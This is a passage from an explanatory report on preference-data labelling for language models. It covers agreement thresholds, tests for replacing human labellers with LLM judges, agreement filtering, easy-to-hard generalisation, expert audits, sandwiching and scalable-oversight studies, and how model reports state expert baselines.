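A developer who required a kappa of at least 0.80 with one expert would reject a perfect labeller. A cut-off of 0.60 would accept the perfect labeller but reject every other expert. In general, under these assumptions, the highest kappa a labeller can reach with one expert is the square root of the experts' kappa with each other. So no labeller can reach 0.80 if the experts' kappa with each other is below 0.64, or 0.60 if it is below 0.36.

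The threshold should depend on how often experts agree with each other. The developer has at least two experts label the screening items, measures how often they give the same label, and checks whether a candidate agrees with each expert about as often. In the table, the experts agree with each other 73% of the time, and the labeller who is right 75% of the time falls six points short of that. The developer can decide whether the lower pay is worth the difference. OpenAI's labellers agreed with its researchers on 77% of pairs, which was as high as anyone could reasonably expect, even though it would miss a 90% target.

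A six-point gap is hard to detect with a short test. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on an agreement rate near 70% is about six points either way, and with 50 pairs it is nearly 13. A screening test of 50 pairs can catch people who guess, but it can't reliably distinguish an expert from a labeller who is right 75% of the time.

The figure of 84% also assumes, among other things, that all the pairs are equally hard. Suppose the experts are always right on 46% of the pairs and guess on the other 54%. They would still agree with each other 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time, so a perfect labeller would match each of them at that same rate. The true ceiling lies between 73% and 84% as long as the experts are equally good, make unrelated mistakes and do no worse than chance on any pair.

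The assumption that the experts' mistakes are unrelated matters more. Suppose a shared gap in their knowledge makes both experts wrong on the same 10% of pairs. If they agree 73% of the time, each is right on only about 73% of the pairs. A perfect labeller would then match either expert about 73% of the time, but so would a labeller with the same gap and the same accuracy elsewhere as the experts. No threshold for agreement with these experts could distinguish between the two labellers.

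The calculation also assumes that one answer is better. On matters of taste, $a$ can instead stand for the chance that an expert takes the majority view among experts. The arithmetic is the same, but the "perfect" labeller then always sides with that majority, which may not be what the developer wants.

### When to trust the reference labels

The weakness of a relative bar is that it drops as the experts' agreement drops. If two experts agree on only 55% of pairs, the same formula implies that each is right about 66% of the time. A labeller who is right 75% of the time would then match an expert on 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for a guesser. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the developer could not reliably tell the two apart.

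The experts' agreement therefore needs its own minimum, high enough for the planned test to separate careful people from careless ones. Where experts fall below it, as the psychiatrists probably would on boundaries and disclaimers, the developer should address the causes of their disagreement before using their labels to screen anyone else.

High agreement can also be misleading. It misled a UCLA team that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll, citing a 1999 article by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein for this example, argue that written rules cannot fully define an idea such as violence and still match what viewers mean by it.

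A team that must reach an alpha of 0.80 before it can publish has a reason to write rules that are simple to apply, because labellers who follow them will agree. One such rule is "count every blow and every fall", but it treats a man who falls off a trampoline much like a man whom the hero kicks through a window. An equivalent rule for preference pairs would be to choose whichever answer cites more sources. Labellers would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would give very little information about which answer was better.

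Near-perfect agreement is more believable when the question is narrow and the facts settle it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants correctly judge when to apply a recorded preference. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The preference should guide the answer if the user has enough credit for that coffee, but not if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. Two people independently judged 200 pairs of such situations and agreed on 99.25% of their judgements (kappa = 0.985).

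Even this figure needs care, because the 200 pairs had gone through revisions and Lu and colleagues report the result separately from the collection they used to test models. It is good evidence that people can answer this kind of question consistently, but weaker evidence about the labels in the test. A developer should measure agreement on a random sample of the items that will serve as the reference. Someone should also check whether the labels make sense on a few items where everybody agreed, since anyone who had seen both programmes would have noticed the UCLA team's mistake.

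### Comparing an LLM judge with the people it would replace

Calderon and colleagues designed their alternative annotator test for the decision to replace people with an LLM judge. They object to the usual practice of reporting a judge's accuracy or kappa, because no accepted standard says which value is good enough. Their test asks whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its own members does. It has six steps:

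1. At least three people label the same sample of items, and so does the LLM. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the LLM, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
3. Count the items on which the LLM's share is at least as high as the person's, and the items on which the person's share is at least as high as the LLM's. A tie counts for both.
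4. Test whether the LLM's proportion of items is significantly greater than the person's proportion minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people against whom the LLM passed. If it is at least 0.5, the LLM can replace the human labellers.

Suppose that three pharmacists and an LLM judge label 100 pairs of answers about medicines. The LLM and the first pharmacist are each compared with the other two pharmacists. The LLM matches those two better on 12 pairs, the first pharmacist matches them better on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the LLM's proportion is 0.82 and the first pharmacist's is 0.88.

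The pharmacist did better, but only by 0.06. The LLM passes against this pharmacist with an allowance of 0.2 (p-value about 0.006) but fails with an allowance of 0.1 (p-value about 0.23). It has to pass against at least two of the panel's three members to replace the panel.

The allowance accounts for an LLM being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the human labellers are trusted experts, 0.15 when they are skilled labellers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. They also recommend a smaller allowance when the human labellers agree poorly with one another.

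The choice of allowance can decide whether a model passes. When the researchers varied the allowance for four of their models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose the value before seeing the results.

The recommended allowance is also largest when the LLM would replace experts. This makes sense financially, since an hour of a pharmacist's time is expensive, but a mistake about warfarin can harm a patient. With enough items and an allowance of 0.2, a judge could pass while doing worse than each pharmacist on a net 15 pairs in 100. Calderon and colleagues say that the allowance should also reflect the consequences of mistakes and that high-stakes fields can demand a higher winning rate. For advice about drugs, a developer would have good reason to set the allowance well below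 0.2.

The researchers tried the test on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, the task closest to preference labelling, in which experts compared two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or a tie.

GPT-4o's results show how far the test's verdict can differ from simple accuracy. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the human majority on 68% of items but did not pass against any of the three experts. On emotional support for queer teenagers, it matched the majority on only 63% of items but passed against three of the four experts. The number of items may explain part of this difference. The MT-Bench experts had labelled about 82 items each, and the emotional-support experts about 640. The test passes a judge only if there is enough evidence that it isn't much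 worse than a person, so a judge may fail only because the sample is too small.

Lopsided labels can have the opposite effect. In a dataset of news summaries, 89% of the majority scores for consistency were 5. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would tie with people on most items and pass without assessing any of the summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting this by giving more weight to items with rare labels.

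An error shared by the whole panel is a harder problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score. If three lay readers all prefer the answer that permits ibuprofen with warfarin, a judge that also picks it will score well, and a judge that picks the safer answer will score worse than all three of them on that pair. The test shows whether a judge can stand in for these particular people, so the choice of people matters a great deal. Someone who wanted a favourable result could also pick weak labellers. The researchers ask users of the test to report how well the labellers agreed, so that readers can check for this.

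Many developers can afford only one expert. The version of the test for this case uses the expert's labels as the reference and compares the LLM with several non-experts. For example, a pharmacist, three crowdworkers and the LLM might all label the same 100 pairs, and the test compares how often each of the others matches the pharmacist. This suits a developer who has a small set of expert labels and must choose between crowdworkers and an LLM for the rest. If the LLM matches the pharmacist more often, it is the better substitute, but it may still be far worse than the pharmacist. The result also depends on one person's judgement being sound.

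The main version can also help with hiring, because the calculation would be the same for a human candidate. A developer could replace the LLM's labels with a crowdworker's and compare the crowdworker with a panel of experts. That would be a more careful form of the relative bar, with an explicit allowance for the crowdworker's lower cost.

### Keeping only the pairs on which labellers agree

A threshold for items usually filters out pairs that labellers disagree about. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* to build training data for a reward model that scores grammar corrections. Three LLM judges each chose the better of two corrections of the same sentence, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three agreed.

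To check the filter, four people judged 50 of the pairs it had kept and 50 it had removed.

| | Kept (judges unanimous) | Removed (judges split) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the four people agreed on the better correction | 31 of 50 (62.0%) | 19 of 50 (38.0%) |
| The judges' choice matched those people's choice | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

People agreed more readily on the pairs that the filter had kept, and the difference was statistically significant. The judges' labels also seem to have been better on those pairs (77.4% versus 57.9%), but there were so few pairs that this difference could be chance. Still, people confirmed the label for only 24 of the 50 kept pairs. They reached no consensus on 19 and preferred the other correction on seven.

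Ryu and colleagues studied grammar, where most fluent readers can see what is wrong. A filter does more harm when some pairs contain a flaw that labellers can't see. For example, the hypothetical lay readers described earlier are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Three of them label each pair.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a hidden flaw | All pairs |
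|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels by majority vote, nothing removed | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| Share of pairs with a unanimous label | 52% | 28% | 46% |
| Correct labels among the unanimous pairs | 98% | 23% | 87% |

The filter raises overall accuracy from 76% to 87% but discards more than half the data. On the pairs with a hidden flaw, accuracy falls from 35% to 23%. When three lay readers agree about such a pair, they have usually all made the same mistake, and the filter removes many of the pairs on which one of them noticed something. The filtered data looks cleaner, but because the labellers agree on every remaining pair, their agreement can no longer be used to detect errors.

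Filtering also changes what the model learns about. The pairs that labellers dispute include careless clicks, but also hard questions and ones on which sensible people differ. A model trained only on the easy cases gets no training on where to draw the line. The scholars of Islamic thought who built NADA dropped only a few questions on which they could not agree, which probably made little difference, but dropping half the dataset in effect changes the task.

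A developer can also use information about agreement less strictly. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who treat disagreement as a sign that an item is hard and move such items to a separate set. The developer can use that set to test whether a model handles hard cases, or send it to an expert along with a random sample of the pairs on which the labellers agreed.

### Training on the disagreement

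Some researchers would keep the disputed items and all their labels. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including toxicity, and their ratings differed for roughly 85% of the answers.

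The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity. The table shows the average change in toxicity score after this training, so more negative numbers are better.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
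|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| First person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 50% more than using the majority rating, and about six times as much as keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information about safety.

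The amount of data could explain some of this. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 answers, and raters agreed completely on about 260 of those. Unless the researchers made the datasets the same size, the version with full agreement had about a twentieth as much training data as the version with every rating, so its poor result would not be surprising. But a developer who filters by agreement will lose data in the same way.

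The result for average ratings is more informative, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping them all. If two people rate an answer 3 for toxicity and one rates it 5, the majority rating is 3 but the average rounds to 4. The average therefore reflects the third person's stronger objection, and that person may have noticed an insult that the others missed. The comparison with majority ratings is still imperfect, because with three people and five possible ratings, some answers have no majority, and dropping them would have left the majority version with less data.

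Using a scale with fewer points is another way to make raters appear to agree, since a 4 and a 5 become the same label. In this study, toxicity also fell less when the scale had fewer points. It fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, such as women, men, liberals and conservatives, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, which is below any conventional cut-off. A developer who insisted on 0.67 would have discarded the whole dataset, even though training on it produced all the difference shown in the table. Low agreement is therefore a poor reason to discard data before finding out why people disagreed.

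The study is a limited guide to other tasks. An LLM judge measured the outcome, although its scores matched human experts' 85% of the time. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the trained models reflected the range of raters' views. And the benefit of keeping every label depends on the minority correctly noticing something the majority missed. When most raters share an error, as they might about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, keeping every label reduces the error's effect without removing it. A dissenting label is then useful mainly as a reason to ask a pharmacist.

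## Whether expert baselines are needed only for hard tasks

A developer who can afford a pharmacist for 500 pairs but not for 10,000 has to decide which pairs the pharmacist should see. One position is that experts should label only hard tasks, because lay labels are adequate elsewhere and experts' time is scarce. Another is that experts should also see some tasks that look easy, because lay people can't tell which ones are hard. A third is that the choice of labeller should depend on whether the label concerns a fact, the use of language or users' own wishes, rather than on difficulty.

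### Easy training questions and hard tests

Reserving experts for hard tasks works best if a model can learn from easy, cheaply labelled questions and still do well on hard ones. The developer would then need experts mainly to check the results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four sets of questions with known answers, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and mathematical word problems.

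The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty in seven ways. Six were based on human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was based on how poorly smaller language models did on the question. They then gave a model either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. Most of the results are for Meta's Llama 2 70B, with some for smaller Llama 2 models, Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B. All of these models are now old.

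Their main measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples also provided:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Untrained}}$$

Each term is a score on the hard test. If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

With eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. Easy examples worked as well as hard ones on the two science sets. The results were similar when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 160 examples, except on the word problems, where easy examples did worse.

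Easy examples could even be a better use of the labelling budget. If hard examples cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones usually produced a better score on the hard test. On the high-school and college questions, easy examples also produced better scores when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

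This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need many hard training examples, but weaker evidence that lay people can label the easy ones. In the college test, the "easy" examples included high-school physics and chemistry, which many crowdworkers would get wrong. Hase and colleagues also think that a few examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has. If lay labels on easy questions rewarded a confident tone, the model might apply that preference to hard questions just as readily.

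### Difficulty for people and for models

Later studies differ on how well training on easy tasks prepares models for hard ones. According to the summary in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models could generalise from easy to hard tasks, even where language models trained directly on easy examples did not. Ding and colleagues (2024) got the best results when training and test questions were equally hard, while Pikus and colleagues (2025) got them by training on the hardest questions.

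Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings of difficulty were part of the problem, so they estimated difficulty from the results of several thousand language models on six sets of questions. Their formula gives the probability that a model answers correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model competing against a question instead of one answer competing against another.

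They divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained each of seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one group and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups, but its results dropped quickly in the harder half. When the training and test groups were very far apart in difficulty, training sometimes made a model worse.

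These results don't directly contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues trained smaller models that already followed instructions. On one of the school-science sets that Hase and colleagues had used, training on any group made almost no difference, so there was little benefit that training on easy examples could recover.

The more useful finding for choosing labellers is that people and models mostly find different questions hard. Questions at each level of difficulty for people were spread fairly evenly across the levels of difficulty for models. A set of questions that people find easy therefore contains many that models find hard, which may be why such a set works well as training data.

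A developer who wants to save expert time cares about how hard an item is for people, because that determines who can label it. The older result still offers some support for reserving experts for items that people find hard. But neither study used preference pairs or lay labellers, and HyPER found that human labels helped most on moderately complex prompts, which suggests that their value doesn't simply rise with difficulty.

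### Wrong labels that nobody disputes

To reserve experts for hard items, a developer has to find those items, usually by looking for disagreement among lay labellers. Suppose several lay people label each of 10,000 items. They all agree on 8,000 items, of which 4% are mislabelled, and split on the other 2,000, of which 30% are. The developer sends the split items to experts, who we assume are always right.

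| | Unanimous items | Split items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels before expert review | 320 | 600 | 920 |
| Wrong labels after experts label the split items | 320 | 0 | 320 |

This is a good use of money. At the $3 per item that Szymanski and colleagues paid dietitians, the developer spends $6,000 to correct 600 errors, or $10 per error. Sending the unanimous items to experts as well would cost another $24,000 and correct another 320 errors, or $75 per error. The error rates in this example are invented, but they are close to the rates at which the expert disagreed with the crowd in the TikTok study.

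But the developer doesn't know about the other 320 errors, because the experts never see the unanimously labelled items. The developer can't tell from the data whether the error rate among those items is 4% or 15%. Unanimous errors are also more likely to be systematic. If 160 of the 320 fall among 400 items about combining medicines, 40% of the labels on that subject are wrong, compared with 3.2% across the whole dataset. Those 160 labels could do more harm to a reward model than the 600 errors the experts corrected would have done, if most of the 600 were unrelated slips.

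*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, shows the same problem with a different signal of difficulty. The researchers had a language model with web search judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. They sampled its verdict 50 times per sentence and measured confidence as the share of samples that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of crowdworkers instead.

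| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unaided crowdworkers on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with crowdworkers who saw its evidence on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The crowdworkers were less accurate than the AI rater overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences they took over (71.3% against 60.5%). This fits the finding that different items are hard for people and for models, and shows that lay people can be useful on items that are hard for a strong model.

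Based on the published percentages, the AI rater alone made about 236 errors and the best combination made about 168. About 125 of those 168 were on sentences where the AI rater had been confident, so no crowdworker's verdict counted. Changing who judged the low-confidence sentences could not have corrected those 125 errors.

### Auditing a random sample

Experts can estimate the number of hidden errors by labelling a random sample that includes items nobody has disputed. If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled items turns out to have a disputed label, the usual 95% margin of error is

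$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 items and 10% disagreement, the margin of error is about four points, so the true rate of disagreement is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

In the invented example, the developer has already sent the split items to experts, so the audit should cover the unanimous ones. A sample of 200 would cost $600 and turn up about eight errors. The true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%, or between 160 and 620 errors among the 8,000 items. That estimate is imprecise, but a developer who had assumed that unanimous labels were correct would learn that some were wrong.

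The audit can also show where the errors are. In the sample, about four of the roughly ten items on combining medicines would have wrong labels, compared with about four of the roughly 190 other items. The developer could then send all the medicine items to a pharmacist. A random sample of 200 can miss a rare subject entirely, with a 13% chance of doing so if the subject makes up 1% of the items, so a developer should sample risky subjects separately.

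Lay labellers can disagree with an expert without being wrong. The dietitians agreed with one another on only three-quarters of pairs, so a 10% rate of disagreement with one of them would be remarkably low. A second expert's labels for the same sample would show how much disagreement to expect.

An audit is therefore a compromise between the first two positions. Experts still spend most of their time on items that look hard, but they spend a small part of it checking whether the rest are as easy as they look.

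### Facts, language and users' wishes

Two examples support choosing labellers by what a label is about rather than by how hard the task is. A family might find it hard to choose between two holiday plans for a toddler, a teenager and a grandfather who hates flying, but a travel agent can't say which plan they would rather have. The warfarin question looks simpler, but only someone with the right knowledge can label it.

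Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as a part of the data where people are, by definition, more accurate than AI. That holds only for the preference itself. A user who is the final authority on which holiday plan sounds more enjoyable can still be wrong about whether the hotel has a lift.

The earlier comparisons partly support this position. Crowdworkers badly underrated human translations of ordinary news, but in the empathy study their ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people seeking support. The difficulty of the tasks would not have predicted either result.

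But a prompt seldom fits just one type. "Write a cheerful text telling Mum she can take ibuprofen for her knee" looks like a request for friendly wording, but if the user mentioned earlier that she takes warfarin, the most important part of the answer is a medical fact. A lay person sorting prompts by type could miss this just as easily as one sorting them by difficulty, so the developer still needs an audit.

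Difficulty also matters within each type. Most adults can check the capital of Australia, and few can check the product of a chemical reaction.

### Specialist questions with web access

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows how far experts can outperform other capable people on questions of fact. It contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine.

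According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of questions correctly, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised a mistake. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

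Random guessing would score 25%. Someone who knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 34%, as the non-experts did. To match the experts' 65%, they would need to know 53% of the answers. Giving crowdworkers a search engine and more time would therefore be a poor substitute for experts on questions like these.

GPQA doesn't show how often ordinary prompts are like this, because its question writers were trying to write questions that non-experts would get wrong. The gap between experts and non-experts is even more artificial in GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of 198 questions, because it includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

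That selection also complicates comparisons with models. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark appeared, and leading models now score well above 65%, which is the experts' score on the full set rather than on Diamond. The original checkers would score 100% on Diamond, because a question was included only if they answered it correctly. For a fair comparison, new experts need to answer the same 198 questions.

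### Non-experts with a model's help

If non-experts with a good assistant could produce the same labels as experts, developers would not have to work out when experts are needed. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this called "sandwiching", because it uses a task on which the model is more capable than typical non-experts but less capable than experts.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model without help from experts or anything experts have written. The non-experts may question the model, compare its answers or train it further. Experts judge the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. The researchers can then change the method and repeat the process until the method works without expert correction.

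Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version at Anthropic. Participants chatted with a language model while they answered 100 specialist exam questions or 100 questions about short stories. They had five minutes for each story question, too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words. The participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The researchers used the tests' existing answers in place of experts. They counted only four people's results for each task, because they excluded one person from each group who had done too well without help.

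Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined these data and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not.

Participants who answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest can outscore the model without any skill at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the participant knows the answer. Accepting the model's answer on the other 70% gives a score of $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 72\%$. If a model with the same 60% score correctly answers every question the participant knows, the combined score is only 60%. The benefit would therefore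 disappear as models learn to answer those questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answer every time.

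Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was still no higher than the model's 75%. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, so letting lay labellers look things up can reinforce their errors.

In the more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could get a model to write a professional specification for a website. Their system divides the job into small parts and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. Users can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses each answer to choose the next question.

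With GPT-5, the resulting documents met 67% of the requirements in a reference specification, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 36% to 55%, the 54% relative improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight. Google's coding tool, which asked the user no questions, scored 46% with the same model.

Zhou and colleagues say that the method lets non-experts produce "expert-level" documents, but the main test did not compare these with documents written by experts. Different language models wrote the reference specifications from real websites, played the non-expert user and graded most of the results. The researchers ran smaller checks with people, who also rated the finished websites.

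The method suits tasks where the user knows what the website should do but has trouble describing it. The user's intention is then the right reference, and expertise helps turn it into a specification. The warfarin question is different because a patient can't supply the missing fact by answering simpler questions about their preferences.

None of these experiments supports dropping the expert baseline. Sandwiching removes experts from daily work, but someone still needs reference labels to check whether the non-experts succeeded.

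### When models outscore the experts

A claim that a model "outperforms experts" means little unless readers know who the experts were and what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge when they publish reports with new models. It covers both meanings of "expert baseline".

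If people graded the answers, the report should describe the graders and their procedure and state how far they agreed. If the report compares the model's scores with people's, it should describe how the developer recruited and motivated those people, give their scores, and explain how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

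*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with earlier Gemini models but left out experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

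On a test of practical virology, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one, so their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 59% on an early single-choice version but 44% when it had to identify every correct option.

STREAM covers how developers report chemical and biological tests, not the quality of the tests. The same questions would be useful for preference data, where "expert" can mean anything from a practising psychologist to someone who has passed a language interview.

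Once a model outscores experts, comparing its score with theirs still shows how capable it is, but their individual labels are a poor guide to improving it further. Graded against a typical GPQA expert's answers, a model that was always right would score only 65%, like the perfect labeller in the previous section, and a model that copied the expert's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

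If an experiment or a program that passes its tests can settle the answer, the developer should use that instead of expert judgement. Otherwise, experts can re-examine the items on which they and the model disagree. In Snow and colleagues' study, disagreement with crowdworkers exposed a wrong reference label. Experts' verdicts may depend on which parts of the model's case they see. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI rater's search results and quotations helped crowdworkers, but adding its reasoning and verdict made them less accurate on the sentences it had got wrong. The study didn't test whether specialists would be harder to mislead.

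Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes "complementary labels", which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a cardiologist might not know what disease a patient has but could still rule out a heart condition.

Such labels can still measure a model's accuracy. Suppose that each question has $K$ possible answers and that experts rule out one of the wrong answers at random. If the model chose the ruled-out answer on a share $q$ of questions, its estimated accuracy is

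$$1-(K-1)q$$

With four options and a model that chose the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, the estimated accuracy is 70%. But the multiplication also magnifies uncertainty, so with 200 questions, a four-point margin on $q$ becomes about 12 points on accuracy. The method therefore needs many more labels than an ordinary expert audit, and the paper suggests combining them with any complete expert labels available.
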